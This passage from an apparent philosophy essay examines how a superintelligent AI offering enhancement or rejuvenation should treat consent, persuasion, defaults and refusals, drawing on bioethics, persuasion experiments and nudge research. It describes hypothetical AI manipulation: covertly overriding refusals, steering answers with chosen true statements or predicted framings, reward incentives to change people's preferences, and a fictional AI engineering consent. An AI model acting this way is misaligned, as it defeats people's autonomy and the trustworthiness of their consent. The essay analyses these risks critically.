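Mei's claim to decide for herself is weaker if her refusal puts other people at risk. Persson and Savulescu fear that a few people with modern weapons could cause what they call ultimate harm, the permanent end of worthwhile life on Earth. They have argued that if safe moral enhancements became available, there would be strong reasons to make them compulsory, because the people who most needed them would be the least likely to want them. Compulsion would not be paternalism in this case, because its main purpose would be to protect everyone else.

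In *Compulsory Moral Bioenhancement Should Be Covert*, the bioethicist Parker Crutchfield argues that if moral enhancement ought to be compulsory, it is a matter of public health, and the authorities should administer it without telling anyone. According to BioEdge, a bioethics news site, Crutchfield reasons that some people would refuse an open program, and the state would have to isolate, fine or even imprison them. A secret program would restrict liberty less and treat everyone equally, though it would sacrifice transparency. In *Moral Enhancement and the Public Good* (2021), Crutchfield adds that humans lack the cognitive and moral abilities to prevent the widespread suffering that pandemics, climate change or even asteroids could cause.

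Vojin Rakić agrees that moral enhancement is important but thinks it should be voluntary. He accuses Persson and Savulescu of a bias toward survival at any cost. Alexander Zambrano objects specifically to secrecy, arguing that covert enhancement to prevent ultimate harm does not meet the conditions for public health measures that restrict liberty, and that it undermines autonomy more than an open program would. Crutchfield rejects both arguments in *It is better to be ignorant of our moral enhancement* (2019).

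Crutchfield is right that openness has a drawback, since a secret program would put no refusers in prison. But a prisoner knows what the state has done to her and can protest, appeal or persuade others that the policy is wrong. Someone whose character the state has secretly altered can do none of these things, and the treatment may have changed the judgment she would have used to object. Secrecy would therefore increase the kind of domination Pettit describes. Secrecy would be even worse with an AI, because Mei could never know whether the AI was honoring her refusals or had decided that her unenhanced character was a public danger.

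A superintelligence also weakens the case for compulsory enhancement of any kind. Crutchfield's argument relies on humans being unable to protect themselves, but an aligned superintelligence could deflect an asteroid or detect an epidemic without changing anybody's character. If a man were building a biological weapon, it could take away his equipment, which would interfere with him far less than altering his mind and would leave alone the millions of people who were not building weapons. Harm to others justifies stopping the harm, but it could justify enhancing someone against his will only if no milder measure would work.

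Mei's refusal might still create smaller risks. Suppose enhanced pilots have far fewer accidents than ordinary ones. Airlines would then have a good reason not to let Mei fly passengers. Her refusal might end a career she loved, but her passengers' safety would not give anyone a reason to enhance her.

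## Consent and refusal when an AI can persuade almost anyone

An AI that may never override a competent refusal can still try to persuade the person who refused. Bob's doctor may try to change his mind, and the judge in C's case said her doctors could do the same. Letting doctors do this is fairly safe, partly because they often fail. If Mei's AI could persuade almost anyone to agree, it would have little need to override her.

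### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Bioethicists mostly classify influence using a scheme from *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King. Rational persuasion uses reasons and arguments, coercion uses threats that a person cannot resist, and manipulation covers everything in between. Blumenthal-Barby (2012), in *Between Reason and Coercion*, objects that this makes manipulation so broad that it includes a professor who offers extra credit for attending a lecture.

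Faden and her colleagues thought that whether manipulation spoils a decision depends on how hard the influence is to resist and how much it interferes with the person's understanding. Blumenthal-Barby finds fault with both tests. A patient can't try to resist an influence she never notices, such as a doctor leaving out one of her options. People can also govern themselves while misunderstanding a good deal. The explorer Martin Frobisher's voyages to collect gold were his own choice, even though he brought home fool's gold.

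*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence, which steers people's decisions without their knowing it. The paper contrasts this with persuasion and coercion, using the example of a car dealer who wants her sales team to work late in summer. If she argues that they will earn more commission, or offers overtime pay, she is persuading them, because they can see what she is doing and decide that it isn't worth it. If she points a gun at them, she is coercing them, because they have only one acceptable option, though they still understand their situation.

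Manipulation in this sense doesn't require lies. Suppose your friends know that you love martinis and worry about your weight, so they post accurate articles about the calories in alcohol where you will probably see them, and you agree that you should drink less. Susser and colleagues think you have still been manipulated, and that you would feel manipulated if you found out why the articles were there. Friends who openly parade martinis in front of you are not manipulating you, because you can take their behavior into account.

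Some philosophers think manipulation can be done openly. Anne Barnhill's example is a blatant guilt trip, and Moti Gorin's is a man who openly tempts his rival for a promotion, a recovering alcoholic, to relapse. Susser and colleagues reply that if a person who sees the influence can't resist it, they are coerced, and if they can resist it but give in, they have acted on bad reasons.

This reply faces a problem when the persuader is a superintelligence. Suppose the AI tells Mei that it wants her to accept enhancement and will use only true statements to convince her. Nothing is hidden, so on this account it is not manipulating her. But awareness matters to Susser and colleagues because it lets people weigh an influence and defend themselves against it, and an AI that can predict Mei's defenses can plan around them. Its arguments don't seem coercive either, even if she can't resist them. Nobody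 can resist a proof that 17 is prime, and the proof coerces nobody. But the proof works only because 17 is prime, while the AI's arguments might have convinced Mei whether or not enhancement suited her.

### Choosing the answer with true statements

The AI may know thousands of true things about enhancement, and Mei has time to hear perhaps fifty. Even if she checked every statement, the AI could steer her answer by choosing which ones to tell her and when. To get a yes, it could wait until the week after Mei has struggled with a book she badly wanted to understand, then tell her about a woman who discovered mathematics at sixty. It could mention only at the end, or only if Mei asks, that the same woman now finds her oldest friends dull. To get a no, it could start with the friends and leave out the mathematics.

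Imagine 1,000 people, half of whom have values that favor enhancement. If the AI only describes the offer and asks, 80 percent of that half say yes, and so do 20 percent of the others. A yes then raises the probability that someone's values favor enhancement from 50 percent to

(0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.20) = 80 percent.

Now suppose the AI argues skillfully for enhancement first, and the rates rise to 99 and 97 percent. After a yes, the probability is

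(0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.97) ≈ 50.5 percent.

The yes now says almost nothing about the person who gave it. It is a record of what the AI wanted.

| What the AI does before asking | Yes, if values favor enhancement | Yes, if they don't | Probability that values favor it, after a yes | Same, after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only describes the offer | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Argues for it | 99% | 97% | 50.5% | 25% |
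| Argues against it | 3% | 1% | 75% | 49.5% |
| Helps people apply their own values | 95% | 5% | 95% | 5% |

An AI can produce refusals in the same way, as the third row shows. A government that didn't want to share power with millions of enhanced citizens might prefer an AI that argued against enhancement. That AI could honor all 980 refusals and truthfully report that it had never overridden anyone. A rule protecting refusals would not help the 485 people who refused even though their values favored enhancement.

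When the AI argues for enhancement, a refusal is still good evidence that the person's values oppose it. Only 20 people refuse, but 15 of them have such values, so the refusals deserve more trust than the many acceptances. This doesn't help the other 485 people whose values oppose enhancement, because they have all agreed to it.

Persuasion can also make consent more informative. In the last row, the AI helps people see what their own values imply, and a yes means more than it did when the AI merely asked. Daniel needs this kind of help. An AI arguing for enhancement will probably claim to be giving it, but outsiders could check this only if they had another way to know what people's values favored. An AI that was sure everyone's values favored enhancement would take a 98 percent acceptance rate as proof that it had explained things well.

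If consent matters as a decision, like a vote, rather than as evidence, part of the reason to honor it is that it comes from the person who gives it. Mei understood the offer, nobody lied to her or forced her, and she said yes. But if she would almost certainly have agreed whatever her values were, the AI settled the matter when it decided to argue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* notes that people commonly think manipulation undermines the validity of consent. Mei's yes has much the same defect, even if the AI's openness means that it did not strictly manipulate her.

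### How persuasive current systems are

The 97 percent in the example is an assumption about a superintelligence. Researchers have measured how persuasive present systems are, mostly on political questions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 19 language models tried to persuade 76,977 people on 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion made the models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual and using larger models mattered less. In a check of 466,769 of the models' claims, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

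*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) later compared AI with skilled people in four experiments, in which 6,923 participants took part in 18,978 typed conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked for about 14 minutes with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

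| Human persuaders | Preparation | Points they moved people | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top scorers in a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, 4 of them world champions | About 8 paid hours of research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 8 more hours, practicing against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

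The AI moved people by about 13 points. No individual human had a higher estimated effect, although the debaters chose the issues and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

Much of the AI's advantage came from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims a partner made had almost no relation to participants' sense that the partner was making things up. A method that works about as well with false claims as with true ones is unlikely to distinguish people who would be suited to enhancement from those who would not.

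In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. So the AI could persuade people to act, though only £1 was at stake.

None of this shows how Ruth would respond. Most people hold opinions about a policy loosely, and nobody in the study had to live with the result. Ruth has thought about death for decades, and her view of it is tied to many of her other beliefs. Even on policy, 48 percent of initial opponents supported the proposal after talking to the AI, so more than half did not. The AI's lead over human persuaders was also smaller among people who already knew more about the issue.

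But the study's AI spent fifteen minutes with a stranger, while Ruth's AI talks to her every day and is far more capable. The participants had also volunteered for paid surveys, and all the conversations were in writing. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the AI's advantage over human strangers may not hold against persuaders whom people already know and trust. Ruth might trust her AI in that way. The experiments give reason to doubt that people will see through a persuasive AI, but they did not measure how much one could influence a choice as deep as hers.

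### An AI that shapes the preferences it serves

Even though the AI wants people to fare well, the way its designers measure success could give it a motive to get an answer that doesn't suit them.

The usual mathematical model of an agent, a Markov decision process, describes it as acting step by step and receiving a reward that depends on what happens at each step. The rule for giving rewards stays the same throughout. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) replaces it with a rule that can change, written R with a subscript θ, where θ stands for what the person wants at the time. The AI's own actions can change θ. If s is the situation before an action a, and s′ is the situation after it, then it is possible that

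R_θ(s, a, s′) ≠ R_θ′(s, a, s′).

Mei might rate the same enhancement as a loss in January and a gain in June because of what the AI said to her in between.

In the earlier example, Mei rates her ordinary life 70 and, once enhanced, rates her new life 90. If designers score the AI by how satisfied Mei is at the end, it gets 70 for leaving her alone and 90 for talking her into enhancement, so it gains 20 points by changing her wishes. Scoring it by what she wants today removes that incentive, but the AI would then keep serving today's wishes even if she later changed her mind on her own. Designers could also let the AI act only when her earlier and later selves both approve. That would prevent manipulation, but it would also forbid much ordinary help, such as teaching someone a subject he doesn't yet care about.

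The 2024 paper compares eight ways of defining what an aligned AI should aim at when preferences can change. It concludes that each may either fail to prevent undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical. It also shows how existing alignment methods may systematically reward questionable influence.

Requiring consent protects people from forced enhancement, but it also gives the AI a reason to persuade them to agree. If the AI gains 20 points from enhancing Mei but may not do so without her agreement, her agreement becomes worth up to 20 points to it.

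The fan-fiction story *Friendship Is Optimal* is built around a rule like this. Hanna, who runs a games studio, creates an AI called Princess Celestia, or Celest-A.I., for an online game based on the children's series *My Little Pony*. The AI's one basic drive is to satisfy everybody's values through friendship and ponies. It does this by uploading people into the game's world, and according to the blurb on Shortform, everything "will be completely consensual."

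According to the story's page on TV Tropes, a wiki about storytelling, the AI in *Friendship is Optimal* understands human psychology so well that it could arrange events to make almost anyone agree to upload, however reluctant they were. Most of its power lies in arranging events, which a rule requiring consent doesn't restrict. As other people upload, those who stay behind watch civilization slowly collapse around them, so refusing gets worse without the AI threatening anybody. One man still refuses, and TV Tropes' *Fridge / Friendship is Optimal* records that the AI lets him die instead of giving him medical help, while continuing to try to convince him. The AI may withhold help because giving it would make refusing easier.

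The wiki also complains that some readers took the story as wish fulfillment when it was meant as horror. Those readers have a point, because the uploaded people seem very satisfied, and a hedonist would find little to object to. But if the choice belonged to the people themselves, the AI defeated the purpose of its consent rule while following its terms. The story can't show that a real AI would behave like this, but it does show that a designer who wanted to protect Ruth would have to limit what the AI may do to get a yes, as well as what it may do after a no.

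### Silence, outside advice and delay

One such limit would forbid the AI to argue for enhancement unless the person asks what it thinks. Genetic counselors have worked this way since the early 1970s, generally avoiding opinions on whether patients should have children. *Beyond Autonomy* (Bloche, 1996) contrasts them with other clinicians. The law of informed consent assumes that a doctor can make a recommendation without compromising the patient's autonomy.

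Bloche's main example shows why some people doubt this. In 1988 a pregnant woman known as Carol Doe learned at a New York hospital that she had HIV. By her account, a nurse told her that the chance of having a baby with AIDS was "great" and that an abortion was desirable. The chief obstetrician later described his conversation with her as much less directive. She had the abortion and sued. At the time, some clinicians put the risk of passing on the virus as high as 65 percent, while later estimates for untreated women were 25 to 35 percent. Critics of such advice argued that the relationship between patient and counselor was so unequal that any attempt to persuade was coercive. This argument goes too far for doctors, whose patients often ignore them, but it is a more serious worry about an adviser that people almost never manage to ignore.

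A ban on uninvited advocacy could keep people from hearing the case for enhancement in time. Daniel may never ask about the memory enhancement because he thinks he already knows what it would do, and Oskar, who has a month to live, has little time to ask. Designers could let the AI correct factual mistakes without being asked, but it could then steer people by choosing which facts to mention. It could also prompt Mei to invite its advocacy, perhaps by mentioning that an old friend of hers has just been enhanced.

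The psychiatrist Jay Katz made a more useful suggestion. When a patient asks what to do, the doctor should promise a recommendation but first ask for the patient's own preferences. An AI could do the same and record the person's answer before it argues for anything. In the example above, that would preserve the informative answers in the first row of the table. If someone said no at first and yes after forty conversations, a reviewer could see that the change needed explaining.

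The person could also consult an independent adviser before her consent took effect. A human adviser would probably lose an open argument with the AI, since even coached debaters were less persuasive than present systems. Limiting the AI to human length and speed would help, as this removed its advantage in the experiments. But that advantage came from how much the AI could say, and a superintelligence might need only fifty well-chosen words to persuade her.

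Another AI might be a better match. If it argued the opposite case, Mei's answer might depend on which AI argued better or spoke last. She would need an adviser with no preferred answer, but she couldn't easily tell whether hers had one. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even if everyone has equal access to persuasive AI, the companies that build it could tilt the outcome by deciding which positions their systems will argue for. Two advisers from the same company might share a bias that neither revealed.

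Some evidence supports waiting. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked their participants again about the policies they had discussed, typically ten months earlier. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first.

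Suppose the AI's arguments for enhancement faded to the same extent, leaving about 14 percent of their effect. Among people whose values oppose enhancement, the share saying yes would fall from 97 percent to about 31. The probability that a person who said yes had values favoring enhancement would rise from 50.5 percent to about 73. So if the AI stayed silent for a year before Mei's consent took effect, her consent would be considerably stronger evidence of her values.

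This borrows a figure from a survey about policies, and a superintelligence could look for arguments with lasting effects. The silence also has to be real, because people who talk to an AI every day give it many chances to renew the effect. Hackenburg and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it. The effect of good advice may fade too, so Daniel could forget why he changed his mind and go back to his old fear.

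Waiting a year would do Mei little harm, but Ruth, at 84, might die in that time, and Oskar certainly would. A waiting period that applied only to acceptance would keep their earlier refusals in force until it ended or they died, even if they now wanted the treatment for good reasons. For someone close to death, the most that can reasonably be required may be to wait a few quiet days and then ask again. Their consent would then be less reliable than Mei's, but a longer wait risks letting them die after they have said yes.

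### Refusing the conversation, and judging the method

Ruth might prefer not to discuss rejuvenation at all. If she had a right to refuse the discussion, she would not have to defend her view of death repeatedly against an AI that never tires. The answer she gave before the AI argued with her would also stand.

Such a right would have to cover more than conversation. The AI could say nothing to Ruth and still talk to her children, choose the articles she reads, or introduce her to a charming man who is 140. The friends in Susser's example influenced the martini drinker this way, without ever raising the subject. An AI that manages much of Ruth's world can hardly avoid affecting what she thinks about, so the most she can demand is that it not act in order to change her answer. Only someone able to inspect the AI's reasons could check that it complied.

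The right would also let people shut out information they would want. Daniel could end the subject before learning that he was wrong. He might allow the AI to tell him once, in one sentence, if his refusal rests on a factual mistake. The AI would decide what counted as a mistake, but it would have much less room to persuade him in one sentence than in a year of conversations. If he then told it to drop the subject, his refusal to discuss it should not count as evidence that he was incompetent, because that would penalize people for using the right.

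Blumenthal-Barby suggests asking whether a person knows that someone is influencing them and how, and what they think, or would think, about being influenced in that way. Their attitude can vary with the relationship. A woman might not mind if her husband used his charm to get her to take out the garbage, but she might object if her doctor used charm to get her to take a medication. People expect doctors to be open with them and to support their patients' own judgment, and an AI that can rebuild people's bodies and minds should meet at least that standard.

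This test can detect influence that the others miss, such as true statements timed for a moment of grief. But the answer may depend on how someone describes the influence. Blumenthal-Barby imagines a doctor who tells a patient the survival rate for an operation but not the death rate. The patient may object if told that the doctor chose that wording to make her more likely to consent, but approve if told that the doctor didn't want to frighten her and thought the surgery fitted her values. Both descriptions can be true, and an AI could offer whichever one would win approval.

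The AI should also ask Mei's permission before it tries to persuade her. If it waits until it has succeeded, she will be glad to have been persuaded, and her approval will have the same weakness as the enhanced Mei's gladness. Beforehand, Mei could say that she will accept arguments, including ones that make her uncomfortable, but that the AI may not use her loneliness, recruit her friends or wait for a time when she is easier to persuade. She could also ask to hear the best case against enhancement alongside the case for it.

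Blumenthal-Barby thinks an influence can fail her test without being wrong. She describes a competent patient who hesitates to take a psychiatric drug, though without it he will lose the ability to make important medical decisions. His doctor sandwiches the risks between descriptions of the benefits, a tactic the patient would probably not endorse if he knew about it. She thinks this may be justifiable because it protects his autonomy in the long run. An AI could make the same argument for manipulating Mei, since enhancement would improve her reasoning for centuries. But unlike the patient, Mei would keep all her current abilities if she refused. If the prospect of greater autonomy later could excuse manipulating her now, it could excuse manipulating anyone who refused cognitive enhancement.

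## Defaults, offers and the order of options

Even an AI that never argued with anyone about enhancement would have to set a default, which is what happens to people who give no answer. Under an opt-in rule, the AI enhances only people who ask for it. Under an opt-out rule, it enhances everyone who has not refused by some date. Under forced choice, everyone has to say yes or no. The AI must also choose how to phrase the question, which option to list first and when to ask. Keeping quiet about enhancement doesn't avoid these choices, since it amounts to an opt-in rule that few people have heard of.

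Opt-in misses people who would like enhancement but never get around to asking, and opt-out enhances people who would have refused if they had read the notice. Forced choice can avoid both mistakes only for people who choose. When Virginia required people to say whether they wanted to be organ donors, about 24 percent of the first million said they were undecided. Unless the AI punishes people for not answering, it also needs a rule for them, and forced choice becomes opt-in with reminders.

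Opt-out is the worst rule for a change like Mei's, because she couldn't get her old mind back, whereas a worker whose employer signs him up for a pension can leave it next month. But opt-in could be fatal for someone of 84, whose default at present is to age and die, if she never opens the letter with the offer. The AI should keep asking her until she gives some answer, even if the answer is that she doesn't want to be asked.

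### Libertarian paternalism

The best-known case for using defaults to steer people is Sunstein and Thaler's *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (2003). It describes a cafeteria whose customers take more of whatever comes first in the line. The director could arrange the food to make her customers better off, at random, to make them as fat as possible, or to match what they would have chosen anyway. She cannot match their choices when those choices depend on the order, though that option sounds the most respectful. Sunstein and Thaler would have her put the fruit first. They call this paternalism because it aims at the customers' welfare, and libertarian because customers can still choose cake. Thaler and Sunstein later required that a "nudge" be "easy and cheap to avoid", a condition quoted in *Libertarian Paternalism* (2016).

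The AI can't avoid influencing people by how it arranges their options, but that doesn't mean it should pick whichever arrangement gets the most people enhanced. A waiter has to list the specials in some order, and he can do so without working out which order will sell the most of a particular dish.

The theory also gives people weak protection against a confident AI. Sunstein and Thaler say that libertarian paternalism gradually becomes ordinary paternalism as it gets harder to decline the planner's choice, and that planners who are especially confident about people's welfare would be willing to impose real burdens on those who decline. They suggest, for example, that employees might have to wait, and perhaps see an adviser, before leaving a savings plan. No planner would have better grounds for confidence than the AI, so by this reasoning it could make Mei sit through a month of counseling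 before it accepted her refusal. A critic writing for Cato Unbound fears that a series of minor steps can eventually make even compulsory enrollment look like a reasonable middle option.

### How strongly defaults work

The behavioral scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein ran a well-known experiment on defaults in 2003. They asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state. When the state's default was not to be an organ donor, 42 percent chose to become donors. When residents were donors by default, 82 percent remained donors, although changing took one click. With no default, 79 percent chose to donate.

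Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries and found that between 4 and 28 percent of people counted as consenting to donation in opt-in countries, against 86 to nearly 100 percent in opt-out countries. Collins complains in *Does presuming you can take a person's organs save lives?* that even Daniel Kahneman misinterpreted these results. The opt-out figures include everyone who never objected, many of whom had probably never thought about it. Actual donation rates differed much less, at about 16.4 donors per million people under opt-out and 14.1 under opt-in, after adjusting for other differences between countries. If an AI enhanced people by default and reported 99 percent consent, that figure would be equally weak evidence that they had chosen enhancement.

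Pensions provide better evidence because the stakes are real and the employees were at the same firm. Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large American company that began enrolling new employees automatically in its retirement plan in April 1998. Among workers with 3 to 15 months of service, 37 percent of those hired in the year before the change had joined, compared with 86 percent of those hired in the year after it. Three-quarters of the automatically enrolled savers stayed at the default rate of 3 percent of pay, which only about a tenth of other savers chose. Madrian and Shea estimate that about 12 percent of the new employees would have joined at another rate without automatic enrollment but ended up at the default. They think some of this was inertia, but also that many employees took the default as advice from the company. People would have far more reason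 to take a superintelligence's default as advice.

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan et al., 2019) pooled 58 comparisons covering 73,675 people and found that opt-out defaults raised uptake by an average of 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points where the choice was yes or no. The effects varied widely, and ten comparisons found no clear effect while two found that the default reduced uptake. Defaults worked better when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo. In the experiments in *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021), defaults had little or no advantage when people took longer to decide.

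Researchers disagree much more about nudges in general. Mertens and colleagues (2022) pooled 447 effects from many kinds of nudge and reported an average of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalyzed the same data to correct for unpublished failed studies, and the average fell to 0.04. Another team's correction put it at -0.01. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), a blog post that was not peer reviewed, objects that both corrections assume a symmetrical spread of effects and so infer many harmful nudges that nobody has observed. It argues that a near-zero average can hide real effects that cancel each other out.

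Government trials avoid most of this problem, because the researchers can see every result. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) collected 126 trials by two American "nudge units", covering 23 million people. The average nudge raised uptake by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 in published academic studies. In the final version, they attribute about 70 percent of the gap to selective publication. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) reached a similarly pessimistic conclusion about nudges toward greener behavior in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*.

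Little of this counts against defaults in particular. DellaVigna and Linos left default changes out of their main analysis and note that they tend to have larger effects. In Maier's analysis, the category of nudges that includes defaults still had an estimated effect of 0.12, with a range from 0 to 0.43, and the evidence was inconclusive. The pension result is also too large to be explained by publication bias. So a default for enhancement would probably have a large effect on people who had no settled view or decided in a hurry, and much less effect on Ruth, whose view is settled. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, reports that telling people about a nudge does not make them less susceptible to it, but that people who already want the option are more susceptible.

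### When the AI knows who will say yes

Human nudgers don't know which people they will influence, or even how many. When DellaVigna and Linos asked forecasters how well the government nudges had worked, the median guess was 4 percentage points, nearly three times the true figure. The company Madrian and Shea studied could not have known in advance which 14 percent would opt out. This ignorance is part of why nudging seems harmless, because the planner changes the odds for a group and each person's own wishes determine her outcome.

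Suppose instead that the AI knows how Mei would answer under each way of presenting the choice. If she would always say no, the presentation makes no difference and the answer is hers. If her answer would depend on the presentation, the AI picks her answer by picking the presentation. She could still easily press either button. But the freedom to opt out protects people because some of them will use it in ways the planner did not intend, and the AI would already have accounted for how she would use it.

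The number of possible arrangements makes this worse. Imagine 300 people who would refuse enhancement under a plain question, and suppose each has only a 5 percent chance of accepting under any other given arrangement. If the AI can choose among 50 of them, and the chances are independent, the number who would refuse every time is

300 × 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 23.

The AI could get at least one yes from each of the other 277 without arguing or lying. A woman with a firm reason to refuse will keep refusing, so real refusals are not independent and the true number of holdouts would be higher. People whose reasons are real but not firm are most at risk.

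Prediction alone takes nothing away from Mei, as a defender could say, but using predictions to decide how to present her options would influence her choice. A wife who knows that her husband will order the soup hasn't ordered it for him. But if she searched fifty restaurants for the one menu from which he would order soup, she would have a good deal of influence on his order.

Sunstein and Thaler's defenders have a better argument. The AI has to arrange the options somehow, and if it can foresee the answer each arrangement leads to, it can't avoid picking her answer, so it may as well pick the one that is better for her. This would follow if the AI had to choose the arrangement based on her predicted answer, but it could choose without using that prediction.

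### Taking the arrangement out of the AI's hands

Tossing a coin is the simplest way to set the order of the options. Sunstein and Thaler mention random order in the cafeteria only as something nobody would advocate, and for fruit and cake they are probably right. Random order makes more sense when the cafeteria's director can predict what every customer will choose. But if the order alone decides whether Mei says yes, a coin toss would decide whether she keeps her mind. The AI could do better by asking her several times, on different days and with the options in different orders, and treating the matter as decided only if her answers agree. If they don't, it should wait. For someone who will soon die, waiting is not safe, and the AI would do less harm by acting on the yes, since she has not steadily refused the treatment and could stop it later.

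Mei could also choose her own default, for example by telling the AI to take silence as a no. Sunstein and Thaler point out that many people would choose not to choose, and this lets them do so under a rule they set themselves. But the AI still has to ask her what the default should be, and it could arrange that question as skillfully as any other.

A public decision would remove more of the AI's discretion, because a legislature could fix the default, wording, order and timing for everybody. The AI might know that Mei would say yes on a lonely Sunday in November, but if the rule were to ask people on their birthdays, it would have to ask her then. Under a uniform rule, a perfect predictor could tailor its offers little more than a human planner could. The rule would also let a majority set the default for people who disagree, although each person could still give their own answer. The AI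 might influence the vote, so people should settle the rule before an AI that capable is advising them.

The economists Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck proposed a way to learn what people want when their choices depend on the frame. They start with the people whose choices don't. In the pension study, 37 percent joined even when they had to sign up, and 14 percent stayed out even when they had to opt out. If nobody does the opposite of whatever the default is, those 51 percent would have made the same choice under either rule. The share of them who wanted to join is

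0.37 / (0.37 + 0.14) ≈ 73 percent.

The other 49 percent took whichever option was the default, so their behavior doesn't show what they want. If they resemble the consistent choosers, perhaps after adjusting for age and income, most of them would also want to join, and automatic enrollment is the better default.

An AI could use this method to choose a default for people who have never considered enhancement. But the method assumes that undecided people resemble those who choose consistently, and people who steadily want a new mind may differ from those who hesitate in ways that matter to the estimate. The better the AI is at finding arrangements that change people's choices, the fewer consistent choosers it can learn from, and those few will be unusually stubborn. Because the method estimates what a group wants, it can't determine what Mei in particular wants. It also gives no reason to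 doubt a refusal that stays the same under every arrangement.

### The reversal test

A steady refusal could still come only from status quo bias, an irrational preference for whatever already exists. Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a test for this in 2006. If someone thinks that raising a trait would be bad, we can ask whether lowering it would be bad too. If she thinks both would be bad, she believes that the present level is the best one, or close to it, and she ought to be able to explain why. If she can't, she may have this bias.

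Mei also wouldn't take a drug that made her less intelligent, so the reversal test applies to her. Bostrom and Ord accept several kinds of reason for keeping the current level, including the burden of changing, the risk, and the possibility that evolution has already produced the best level. The AI's assumed competence removes most of the burden and risk, and there is little reason to think that evolution selected for what would make Mei happy.

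Bostrom and Ord also propose a stronger version of the reversal test. Suppose a pollutant is about to damage everyone's brain, and Mei accepts a permanent treatment that raises her intelligence just enough to offset the damage. Years later the pollutant clears, and she will become much smarter unless she takes a drug to prevent it. If she would let that happen, her objection to being smarter probably came from attachment to the status quo. Taking the drug would show that she prefers an ordinary mind.

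But Mei refuses because she values the person she is, and that reason is meant to favor what she already has. A man can refuse to exchange his wife for a wittier or a duller woman without believing that she has the ideal amount of wit. The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended this kind of conservatism, arguing that people have reason to keep valuable things they already have even when they could replace them with something better. The test is an objection to Mei's refusal if she claims that human intelligence is at its best level for everyone, but not if she claims only that this mind is hers.

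Ruth has more to explain, because she says that a life has a proper length. If people usually lived to 150, she might put that length at 150. The AI could tell her so, and she might find it troubling. She could also answer that a life's proper length depends partly on when one's friends and generation die, so it would be reasonable for her view to follow the usual lifespan. If the AI did uncover a bias, that would be a reason to tell her about it, but it wouldn't make her refusal incompetent, because nearly everyone prefers what they are used to.

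### Offers people would rather not receive

Ruth may wish that nobody had made the offer, even though she can decline it. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued in a 1982 essay that more choice is not always better. Choosing takes time and worry, and having a choice makes a person responsible for the result. For example, once parents can test for a disability before birth, others may hold them responsible for having a disabled child.

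Velleman made a related point about the right to die. If you invite someone to dinner, he can no longer be absent without having chosen to be. Velleman worried that offering patients euthanasia would similarly leave them needing to justify staying alive. The AI's offer leaves Ruth needing to justify dying. Before it, she was an old woman who would die in a few years, and nobody asked her why. Refusing the extra years won't restore that position, because her grandson can now ask why she is choosing to leave him.

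Yudkowsky discussed harms of this kind in two posts from 2008. *Harmful Options* observes that an extra option should never hurt a perfectly rational agent, who can ignore it, but can hurt people, who have to work to resist temptation. *Devil's Offers* considers a novel by John C. Wright in which a superintelligent machine will make even ruinous changes to its owner's mind if he orders them. The novel presents this as something people must accept in order to be free. Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence had put these dangers within reach of people who had not found them on their own. The freedom to build something dangerous does not necessarily include a right to be given it.

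This gives the AI a reason to withhold some offers, such as redesigning a mind to want only more redesign, but only a weak reason to withhold rejuvenation. If the AI never mentioned rejuvenation to Oskar, to spare him an awkward decision, he would die this month without having decided anything. Silence wouldn't protect Ruth for long either, because she would notice her neighbors getting younger.

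The AI might correctly predict that Ruth would prefer never to have heard of rejuvenation. But if it kept quiet, it would be declining nine centuries of life on her behalf. So it should make the offer once, in plain words, and ask whether she wants to hear about it again. This will leave people who would rather not have known worse off, but the AI can't ask whether they want to know without telling them.

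## Refusals meant to bind a later self

Ruth may want her refusal to hold after she can no longer repeat it. She has seen friends with dementia agree to whatever a kind nurse suggested, so she tells the AI, "Never enhance me, even if I lose capacity." This is an advance directive, an instruction about how others should treat a person once she can no longer decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* explains that some directives only name who should decide, while others, often called living wills, set out what the patient wants.

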